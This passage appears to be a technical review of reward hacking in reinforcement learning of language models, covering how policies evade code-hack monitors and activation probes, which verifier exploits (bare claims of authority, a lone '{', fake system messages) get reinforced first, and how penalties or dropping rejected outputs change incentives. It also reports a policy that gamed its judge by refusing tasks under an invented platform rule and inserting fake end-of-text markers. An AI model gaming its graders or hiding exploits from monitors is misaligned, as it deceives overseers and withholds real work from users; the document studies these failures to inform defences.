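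Training can shift a model's responses towards those the monitor misses. When a response has a positive advantage, training makes all of its features more likely, including ones irrelevant to the task. If the monitor errs at random, hacks with an explanation attached escape detection as often as hacks without one, so both earn the same reward on average, and over many samples training favours neither. If the monitor misses explained hacks more often, they earn more and become more common. The monitor's detection rate then falls, although the monitor itself has not changed.

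Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one hack in five comes with an explanation, and that the monitor catches 60% of those and 75% of the rest, or 72% overall. With the rewards above, an explained hack is worth 1.70 points and a plain one 1.25. By the KL formula with β = 0.1, the ratio of explained to plain hacks goes from 1:4 to about 22:1 at the optimum, and the detection rate drops to 61%. A monitor that caught a random 72% of all hacks would get the same score on a test set drawn from the starting policy. But it would make both kinds of hack worth 1.34 points, so the ratio would stay at 1:4 and the detection rate at 72%.

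Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, give a formula for the random case. Let a be the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers and b the rate at which it rejects correct ones. If the errors depend on nothing else about the response, then

average reward = a + (1 − a − b) · c,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO's baseline removes the constant a. What remains is the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − a − b. With 10% errors in both directions J is 0.8, with 30% it is 0.4, and with 50% it is zero and the policy learns nothing. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the scale again.)

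As long as J is positive, correct answers still earn more than wrong ones, so random errors mostly slow learning down. If there is a KL penalty, they also change the optimum, because multiplying the reward by J has the same effect on it as leaving the reward alone and raising β to β/J. With 30% errors in both directions, the penalty is in effect two and a half times as strong.

Experiments broadly agree with the formula, with exceptions. In work by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where the formula predicts only slower progress.

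Systematic errors can do far more damage at the same rate if the policy can produce whatever triggers them. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who modified a correct checker so that it also accepted any response containing a chosen trigger word. With one trigger, the policy's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unmodified checker. With another, it levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

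The damage in these experiments tracked the product of two quantities that a filter's static error rate doesn't measure: how often the starting policy used the trigger, and how much more reward a response got with it than the policy's average. This explains the result for the half-working trigger, since a policy that can solve most of its problems loses reward by relying on a trick that works half the time. On problems the policy rarely solves, exploiting the same partial error would presumably increase its reward, so whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy and the task as well as the filter.

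The direction of an error also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies exploited a verifier that gave too much credit, mainly by padding their answers with citations. The padded answers were no longer than the others, so a filter on response length would have missed them. When noise made the verifier give too little credit, the trained policy was better than its reward indicated.

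### What the policy learned to write

Wong and colleagues looked for learned evasion in the text of the hacks. An LLM read samples from the runs monitored by Qwen3 235B and proposed features that seemed distinctive, such as a comment or a way of laying out the code. The researchers merged these into a list and checked whether the monitor was more or less accurate on hacks with each feature, and whether the feature was more common in monitored runs than in unmonitored ones.

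| Feature of the hack | Monitor's accuracy when present | Share of hacks, no monitor | Share of hacks, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | Lower | 5% | 29% |
| Printed test cases with labels | Lower | 5% | 21% |
| Printed claim that all tests passed | Lower | 0% | 2% |
| Comment admitting the code is broken or inefficient | Higher | 42% | 6% |
| Comment about the role of the test function | Higher | 37% | 13% |
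| Response starts directly with code | Lower | 90% | 64% |

Most of these rows fit the mechanism. Explanations and printed test results, which make an exploit look like diligent work, became several times more common, and admissions of non-working code nearly disappeared. The monitor had been instructed to distrust a response's comments about itself, but this was evidently not enough.

The last row is the opposite of what evasion would predict, because hacks that started directly with code became rarer even though the monitor was less accurate on them. One likely reason is that features change together, and a response that gains an introduction for some other reason can no longer start with code. The individual correlations are also small, between about 0.03 and 0.17 in size, and responses from the same run are not independent. The evidence for evasion comes more from the overall shift in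 style, together with the monitor's falling accuracy, than from any single feature.

In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B, its accuracy dropped by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the resulting responses to the three monitors that were not used in training. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. With only three runs, the confidence intervals are wide, ranging from about 12% to 51%.

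Some of this loss could occur without any evasion. All four monitors are better at passing honest code than at catching hacks, so their accuracy falls as hacks make up more of the responses. The error rates in the static test imply that about 37% of its responses were hacks. If every response were a hack and the monitors kept their static detection rates, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 would each lose about 18 percentage points, Kimi K2.5 about 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 3. A higher share of hacks could therefore explain much of GLM 5.1's loss, but very little of Kimi K2.5's or DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The policy seems to have learned tricks that also work on at least those two monitors, even though it was not trained against them.

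This is a problem for a developer who holds back a second LLM to check the first, because the second may have the same blind spots. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger monitors or better prompts might avoid them.

### Errors that were not there to test

Fixed test sets have a further limitation for probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input instead of its text. A probe's output depends on both the response and the weights of the model that processes it, and training changes those weights.

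Wong and colleagues first used a probe trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. It was 76% accurate on the coding test set and caught 51% of the hacks. In every run that penalised the policy for this probe's flags, the policy started with hacks that the probe already missed. The activations changed only after hacking had become dominant. When the researchers passed the same responses through the trained policy and the starting model, the probe's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.24 lower with the trained policy. The shift was concentrated around the layer that the probe read. No test set of responses could have contained this error, because it arose during training.

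A much better probe did not remove the problem. The researchers trained one on hacks from three unmonitored runs of the same coding task, and it reached 93.5% accuracy on held-out responses. When they repeated those three runs with the probe in place, the policy never started hacking and the probe's scores did not drift. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by 0.32 even though its static accuracy was the same.

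Filters can also lose accuracy just because training moves the policy to responses the test set did not cover. In another of Wong and colleagues' tasks, the policy writes short biographies and learns to invent facts because the reward gives too much weight to detail. A probe for invented facts caught 68% of the hacks in its test data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the behaviour took hold in training.

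Both of a filter's error rates can also change when the policy improves honestly or the developer moves on to harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that checks answers without a reference solution. The verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and under 1% of those to the easiest quarter.

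Accuracy on a fixed test set still has some predictive value, particularly when the differences are large. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two LLM verifiers for medical and scientific answers. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and then declined, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at its last checkpoint. On the medical questions, 15–21% of the credit that GPT-OSS-120B newly granted during training was wrong by the panel's standard. But that share did not rise as training went on, which is what one would expect if the policy had not learned to exploit the verifier's errors.

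## When one exploit is blocked, where does the policy go next?

Blocking one exploit doesn't change the relative odds of the other responses at the KL optimum, but in a short run, which exploit the policy finds first matters more. Lyu and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict that exploit before training. In four of their runs, they also added a rule that rejected one kind of exploit before it reached the judge, to see what the policy did instead.

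### Counting rewarded exploits

Lyu and colleagues estimate how often the policy will write an exploit and the judge will accept it, using a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-acceptance rate.

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that match a given pattern, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect responses matching that pattern that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

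In one run, the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and the policy wrote 256 responses per step. About 2.13% of responses were bare claims of authority, such as a statement that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted these 61% of the time. The exposure was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 rewarded exploits per step. The judge accepted another pattern, a claim that theorems prove the answer correct, 90% of the time, but only 0.59% of responses took that form, so its exposure was 1.35. The policy began exploiting the claim of authority at step 60, even though a static test of the judge would rank the claimed proof as the bigger risk.

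The policy in these experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, which trained on maths problems with integer answers. Before any intervention, it wrote the study's fourteen exploit patterns so rarely that exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with exploit strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared once at each dose. They then sampled each policy to measure its propensities, and measured each judge's false-acceptance rates on 471 problems.

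The 36 main runs used seven judges, and three of the runs were controls with nothing planted. Every ten steps, the researchers measured the share of the policy's outputs that were wrong answers the judge accepted, with a separate figure for each pattern of wrong answer. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

Policies exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure of the fourteen, where exposure is the false-acceptance rate multiplied by the propensity. That pattern also had the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs it had neither.

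Exposure also explains why, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a policy hacked a fine-tuned answer checker but not the less accurate model it came from. Lyu and colleagues used both as judges, with the same starting policies and hard problems. Policies exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned checker was more accurate on ordinary responses (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

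In the main runs, exploit strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than one would expect in ordinary data. So the researchers added six runs, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different patterns. The percentages in the table are false-acceptance rates.

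| Judge | Higher-exposure pattern | Exposure | Exploited from step | Other pattern | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority (61%) | 3.33 | 60 | Claimed proof (90%) | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority (61%) | 3.37 | 50 | Claimed proof (90%) | 0.89 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (69%) | 4.33 | 40 | "Thought process:" (86%) | 1.46 | 50 |
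| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (69%) | 4.55 | 40 | "Thought process:" (86%) | 1.24 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claimed proof (90%) | 3.23 | 60 | Fake system message (30%) | 1.43 | never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claimed proof (90%) | 3.66 | 50 | Fake system message (30%) | 1.55 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first every time. Exposure also roughly predicts when a pattern will take hold. In the main runs, patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they took hold, and the number of steps this took was close to inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with half the exposure needs about twice as many steps.

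### Four runs with one pattern blocked

Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by repeating four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. The judge scored every other response as before. They picked runs where exposure and the false-acceptance rate predicted different exploits once the rule was in place, and recorded the predictions before training.

In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy first exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited first without the rule. A developer who found the judge's worst weakness through testing and wrote a filter for it would therefore have blocked something that this policy was not about to use.

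In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. Both times the policy moved to another pattern, and the block delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. With the fine-tuned checker as the judge, the policy moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the judge, the prediction failed. Exposure pointed to fake system messages, which the policy wrote often and the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge also accepted 26% of the starting policy's outputs overall, so a fake system message did hardly better than an ordinary attempt. GRPO rewards a response only for beating its group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, a pattern's average advantage is proportional to

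(false-acceptance rate − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

With q at 26%, this comes to 0.09 for the fake system message and 0.80 for the claim of authority, which the policy exploited. In principle, weighting this quantity by propensity gives a better score than exposure, but it did not predict this run either. It ranked the claimed proof above the claim of authority, though their exposures were almost the same (2.15 and 2.04). The two were so close that the policy may have exploited the claim of authority by chance.

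The short delays suggest that in both runs the next exploit was close behind the blocked one. The same rule could work much better when the next exploit is far behind. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the newest judge in the study, accepts "{" on 85% of problems but the next string, "Thought process:", on only 3%. Even if the policy wrote "Thought process:" in 4.4% of its responses, about the rate the heaviest planting achieved, the string's exposure would be under 0.4. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. A rule against "{" would therefore probably have kept a 300-step run with this judge free of all fourteen patterns, though Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

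Four runs is a very small sample, and only two of them blocked the exploit that the policy had been using. The researchers also chose the runs because two predictors disagreed, so they are not a random sample of what blocking does. The rule was also unusually good: it recognised whole families of responses, such as any answer consisting only of symbols, and its detectors made no errors on thousands of labelled examples. A small variation on the old exploit would not have passed, so the policy had to find a different kind. If the filter had gaps, the policy could also use a variation on the old exploit.

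### Later takeovers

In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second exploit took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often.

The first run with Qwen2.5-7B in the table shows how this works. At the start, the judge accepted a little over a fifth of the policy's outputs. It accepted outputs with "{" or "Thought process:" much more often, so both patterns had a positive average advantage. "{" spread first because the policy wrote it almost four times as often. As "{" filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards its own 69%. From then on, a pattern could spread only if the judge accepted it more than 69% of the time. "Thought process:" met that threshold and had replaced "{" by the end of the run.

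A higher-reward exploit can replace the current one only if the policy still produces it. In the first run in the table, the claimed proof had disappeared from the policy's outputs by the time the claim of authority dominated, so the policy never switched to it.

This complicates the result that blocking the judge's most-accepted pattern made no difference. Such a block doesn't change which exploit comes first, but it removes the pattern most likely to come second. A developer who waits for an exploit to appear and then blocks it also can't rely on exposures measured before training, because training has already changed how often the policy writes everything else.

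### Why only hard problems

Lyu and colleagues classed problems as hard if the untrained policy solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven of the pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

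The explanation again lies in GRPO's group comparison. In a group of eight responses of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response gets

advantage = √( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A rejected exploit is also penalised more on easy problems, because the judge accepts most of the other responses in its group. If the judge accepts an exploit pattern 61% of the time, the pattern's average advantage is about +0.9 when the group's acceptance rate, q, is 21%, and slightly below zero when q is 64%. So on easy problems, the policy does at least as well by answering the question.

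The formula implies that blocking one exploit strengthens whatever still earns a reward. Suppose the judge accepts three responses in a group of eight, two copies of exploit A and one of exploit B. Each gets an advantage of 1.2. If a filter now gives both copies of A zero reward, B is the only rewarded response in the group and its advantage rises to 2.5. A correct answer in B's place would gain just as much, but on problems the policy can't solve, only another exploit can earn the reward.

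Difficulty may not fully explain the difference between the hard and easy problems, because they came partly from different datasets. The division by the standard deviation explains only part of it, since without that step an accepted exploit would still have been worth about 0.8 on hard problems and less than 0.4 on easy ones.

These runs have other limits. Nine of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems ended without any exploitation, and in eight of the nine no pattern reached an exposure of 1.92. These runs show that low exposure protects a judge for 300 steps, which is short. None of the runs had a KL penalty. The policy was small, and a larger one might write exploits outside the fourteen families. The test of whether heavier planting caused more exploitation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), though the result was in the expected direction,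 with all seven exploited patterns at the highest dose and none at the lowest.

Planting is a smaller concern than it may seem. Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into writing "Thought Process:" without any planting and despite a KL penalty, so a larger policy can start out writing some exploits often enough for training to reinforce them.

### What makes an exploit easy to find

Coding tasks allow a test using exploits that nobody planted. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, most with the test-overwriting loophole from Wong, Engels and Nanda's experiments. They recorded when hacks first made up half of all responses.

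A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. This counts against exposure as the explanation, since a successful hack earns full reward here whichever policy writes it. Sampling more responses per problem made hacking start earlier, as exposure would predict, and so did putting easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. This fits what Lyu and colleagues found. When Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose better orderings, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. The tasks differ too much to compare this delay directly with the 10 and 20 steps gained by blocking a pattern, but problem order clearly has a large effect.

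A second loophole in the same study shows that the most common exploit at first does not always come to dominate. The prompt included a few example tests, and passing those was enough to earn full reward. Much of the code that did so was wrong and happened to pass. Code that listed the expected outputs was far rarer at first, but it eventually dominated. One likely reason is that listing the outputs works on any problem that shows them, whereas a wrong solution that happens to pass helps only on that problem.

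When judges grade open-ended answers, the exploits are often features of style. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed for studying how policies discover these exploits. One judge scores each response from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Because the researchers know which feature earns the bonus, they can see when the policy starts to exploit it.

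Qwen3-4B was trained on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset, with one rewarded feature per run. The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps of each run, is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses. The last column shows the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. Without any bonus, the trained policy scored 47.4 on health and 33.3 on instructions.

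| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

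On both tasks, the policy found features sooner when they were more strongly correlated with good answers. Training on good answers makes such features more common anyway, before the bonus has much effect. In two further runs, the policy never exploited the bonus, and Wang and colleagues think it rarely wrote the rewarded feature in the first place. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start sooner, at step 70 instead of 133 for particular words on the health task, and at step 262 instead of 316 for the fixed format.

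After discovery, an exploit seems to spread more slowly if it is harder to write. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. In training, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus. On the health task, the particular words went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

CHERRL does not show a policy moving from one exploit to another, because each of its six runs contained only one bias. Six runs are also little evidence for a general rule. But the results suggest two problems for a developer who blocks exploits in the order they appear. The early exploits are features that good answers also have, so they are hard to block without rejecting good answers. The exploit that appeared last on each task, self-praise, did the most damage.

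### Blocking exploits one after another

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, blocked exploits repeatedly during training. Their policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes strategies for someone subject to a set of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions, and a simulator scores the outcome. Whenever the policy exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch in plain language and adds it to a list. Any later strategy that violates a patch gets a reward of zero. The list works as a rejecting filter that keeps growing, but the policy can read it in its prompt.

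In five environments, the researchers continued this for 100 iterations. By the end, the policy had found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each environment, and the lists had grown to between 12 and 58 patches. The patches reduced the policy's reward. Scores peaked by iteration 12 in three environments and by iteration 50 in all five, and the pass rate in the final iteration was zero in four. But the policy kept finding loopholes throughout. Many of its later strategies used the same mechanism as an earlier one, reworded to comply with the patch. Liu, Mou and colleagues attributed this to patches that targeted an exploit's wording, not its mechanism.

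Updating the policy's weights helped it find more loopholes. Across 32 environments based on real regulations, the trained policy rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed, compared with 43% for the same model with the same growing list in its prompt but no training. These counts are approximate because a language model served as the simulator and matched strategies to loopholes. Some of the loopholes may also be closely related.

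During a run, a policy may use only a small fraction of the exploits available to it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a model for tasks such as software repair, describes an agent that searched for weaknesses in training environments the developers had already cleaned up. The agent found many exploits that the policy had never used in training.

### What policies learn against stronger judges

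A developer can also make exploits harder to find by using a better judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that score immediately with judges that reason first. They treated the 0-to-9 scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

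Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most reached the judge's maximum score of 9 while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, tested with the largest of these judges, did not prevent it either.

Policies trained against reasoning judges did well by both standards. They improved slowly for several hundred steps, and then their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose sharply between steps 700 and 1,000. The researchers read the outputs of one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing essays. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, a note that the response had correctly refused, and the text of the invented rule, which prohibited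 exactly what the user had asked for. All of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. Only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%, but the policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It had learned to insert fake end-of-text markers and to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting policy.

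The judges' accuracy on a fixed test set would not have predicted these results. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, given grading criteria written by gpt-oss-120b, agreed with that model slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Policies trained against it still hacked in the ordinary way, scoring high with their own judge and low with gpt-oss-120b. So did policies trained against reasoning judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Perhaps the judges that did learn from it also picked up its blind spots, so the responses that fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

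The judge's prompt already contained something like a filter. In preliminary experiments, Liu, Yu and colleagues had seen policies write text designed to manipulate the judge, so they added markers around the response and an instruction to give any manipulative response a very low score. The policies found the invented-policy strategy despite these defences. The researchers then rewrote the prompt several times to target that strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

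## Does it matter whether a rejected output is penalised, scored zero or dropped?

A training program can give a rejected response a negative score, score it zero like any other failure, or drop it from the update. In GRPO, this choice also changes the advantages of the responses that passed.

### One group of eight

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question. One is correct and scores 1, five are wrong and score 0, and two are exploits that the judge would accept but the filter rejects. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group's mean.

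| Treatment of the two exploits | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +0.625 | −0.375 | +0.625 |
| Rejected, scored −1 | +1.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| Rejected, scored 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Rejected and dropped | +0.833 | −0.167 | no update |

A score of −1 discourages the exploits most, but it also pulls the group's mean down to −0.125. The five wrong answers that the filter didn't flag score 0, which is above average, so training makes them more likely. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, this happens whenever rejected answers outnumber correct ones, so one rejection is enough in a group with no correct answer.

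An exploit that scores 0 gets the same reward as any other wrong answer, so training mildly discourages both. If the group contains no correct answer, all eight rewards are equal, and the policy learns nothing about the exploits.

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which a penalty increases. After the division, the correct answer's lead over a wrong one is 2.8 if the exploits score 0, 1.6 if they score −1 and 0.9 if they score −2. So the heavier the penalty, the less the update favours right answers over wrong ones.

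Fixed rejection scores go back to early work on RLHF for language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a chosen style. A continuation with no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens got a reward of −1, whatever its style. Summaries with no line break between their 55th and 75th tokens also got a reward of −1.

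That penalty was fairly mild, because the researchers had scaled the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting policy's outputs, so plenty of well-formed texts would have scored below −1. On a prompt where the policy could only produce well-formed texts that scored below −1, breaking the rule earned a higher reward than following it. The same can happen with a filter against exploits if a rejected output scores higher than an honest failure.

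### Dropping a response gives it an average reward

In the example, the six answers that pass the filter have a mean reward of 1/6. If the program gave each exploit a reward of 1/6 instead of dropping it, the group's mean would still be 1/6. The exploits would have an advantage of zero, and the other answers would be exactly as far from the mean as before. Dropping a response is therefore equivalent to giving it the average reward of the responses that passed. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds a constant factor, about 1.18 here.)

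Dropping rejected outputs withholds the reinforcement that the exploits among them would have received without a filter, but it does not discourage those exploits. Whether they become more or less common depends on what the policy learns from the other responses.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) contains a formula that makes the difference clear. It concerns responses that hit a length limit, but it applies to any filter that gives rejected responses a score of 0:

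average reward = (share of responses that pass) × (average score of those that pass).

If rejected responses score 0, the policy can raise its reward by getting more responses past the filter or by improving the ones that pass. If the program drops rejected responses instead, the policy can raise its reward only by improving the ones that pass. *EasyPPO* (2026) derives the same result for PPO, an older algorithm that estimates its baseline with a separate network.

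Length limits also provide most of the experimental evidence. Training programs cut off responses at a maximum number of tokens, and a truncated solution usually has no final answer to grade. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, originally punished truncated responses. Its developers worried that this also punished sound, long reasoning. When they masked truncated responses out of the loss, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 36. They later added a penalty that grows from 0 to −1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit, and the score rose from 38 to 41.

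Several later projects found that dropping truncated responses made truncation worse. The Skywork team compared three ways of handling these responses on a seven-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Scoring them 0 made them rarer. Dropping them before computing the group's mean made the finished responses more accurate, but truncation kept increasing and overall accuracy fell. The team described this as a form of reward hacking.

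In the third treatment, truncated responses counted as zeros in the group's mean, but the program did not update on them. The results fell between those of the other two treatments, and the group of eight suggests why. The correct answer gets +0.875 and the five wrong ones get −0.125 each, which adds up to +0.25, so on balance the update still favours responses that pass. Dropping the truncated responses before taking the mean makes the sum zero.

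In *EasyPPO*, dropping truncated responses from all updates pushed the share of responses that were truncated towards 100%. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) also reports a rise when they were dropped, possibly because many of them were repetitive and the policy never got negative feedback for repetition. Its developers went back to a negative reward. In *VL Norm* (2025), dropping truncated responses led to the longest responses of any method tested. A graded penalty led to the shortest, which also limited the model's performance.

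*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) helps reconcile these results with DAPO's. Dropping truncated responses helped in its first stage of training, which had a limit of 8,000 tokens, but penalising them worked better in the last stage, which had a limit of 32,000. A tight limit presumably cuts off many good solutions, while a response that runs past 32,000 tokens is more likely to be unproductive.

Dropping a rejected output makes most sense when the rejection is weak evidence about the quality of the response. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), a report on training a small research agent, describes a training program that either removes an attempt or gives it a neutral reward when the task fails because a tool or website is broken. The two have nearly the same effect if "neutral" means average. An exploit is different because the policy wrote it and could have written something else.

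Dropping also weakens the update. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that a response with zero advantage still counts toward the batch size when the program averages the gradient. If the filter drops half the batch, the update is half as large as the remaining responses alone would produce.

### When does a penalty make hacking unprofitable?

The rewards in Wong and colleagues' coding task are simple enough to calculate this. Valid code earns 0.5 points, passing the tests by either route earns 3 more, and a flag subtracts 3.

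Let a be the monitor's accuracy, assumed to be the same on hacks and honest attempts, and let s be the share of problems the policy can solve. On average,

- a hack earns 3.5 − 3a;
- an honest attempt earns 3s + 0.5 − 3(1 − a).

The two are equal when

a = 1 − s/2.

Wong and colleagues do this calculation only for a 90% accurate monitor. The general formula is not in their paper, but it follows from their rewards. Their policy solves 35% of its problems at the point when hacking usually breaks out, which makes the break-even accuracy 82.5%. A policy that solved only 10% of its problems would need a 95% accurate monitor.

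The size of the penalty matters as well. The researchers tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for passing the tests.

| Penalty | Reward left for a caught hack | Break-even accuracy at s = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 2.0 | none |
| 3 points | 0.5 | 82.5% |
| 6 points | −2.5 | 66.3% |

With the smallest penalty, a caught hack would still earn 2 points, while an honest attempt earns 1.55 on average, so even a perfect monitor would not make honesty the better-rewarded option. This fits the finding that light penalties did not reduce hacking. The policies kept hacking and incurred the penalty, without needing to evade the monitor.

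Real monitors usually have different error rates on hacks and honest attempts. If a monitor catches a share c of hacks and falsely rejects a share f of honest attempts, hacking stops paying when

penalty × (c − f) > 3(1 − s).

Wong and colleagues ran their deception probe at three thresholds. At the strictest, it caught 13% of the hacks in their coding test set and falsely rejected 0.8% of the other responses. By this formula, the required penalty is 16 points. At the standard threshold, it caught 51% with 9.6% false rejections, and the required penalty is 4.7 points. At the most lenient, it caught 88% with 39.7% false rejections, and the required penalty is 4.0 points. Going from the standard to the lenient threshold changes the incentive to hack only a little but increases false rejections fourfold.

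Giving every flagged response a total of 0, instead of subtracting 3 points, would lower the break-even accuracy at a 35% solve rate from 82.5% to about 69%. It would fall because a caught hack would lose the half-point it otherwise keeps for valid code, and a falsely rejected honest attempt would get 0 instead of −1.45 on average.

If rejected outputs are dropped, the monitor has no break-even accuracy below 100%. A caught hack has an advantage of zero, and a missed one earns the maximum of 3.5 points. Hacking therefore has a positive average advantage as long as the average reward is below 3.5 and the monitor misses some hacks. A better monitor slows the spread of hacking but doesn't make its advantage negative.

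All these figures hold only if the monitor's error rates stay constant. If the policy learns to evade the monitor, c falls and the penalty needed rises.

### Stronger penalties and their side effects

Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using a monitor's output. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every flagged response. A progressive penalty is proportional to the monitor's score, so even a slightly suspicious response loses some reward. Screening, their version of dropping, excludes flagged responses from both the group's mean and the policy gradient, but still applies the small KL penalty to them.

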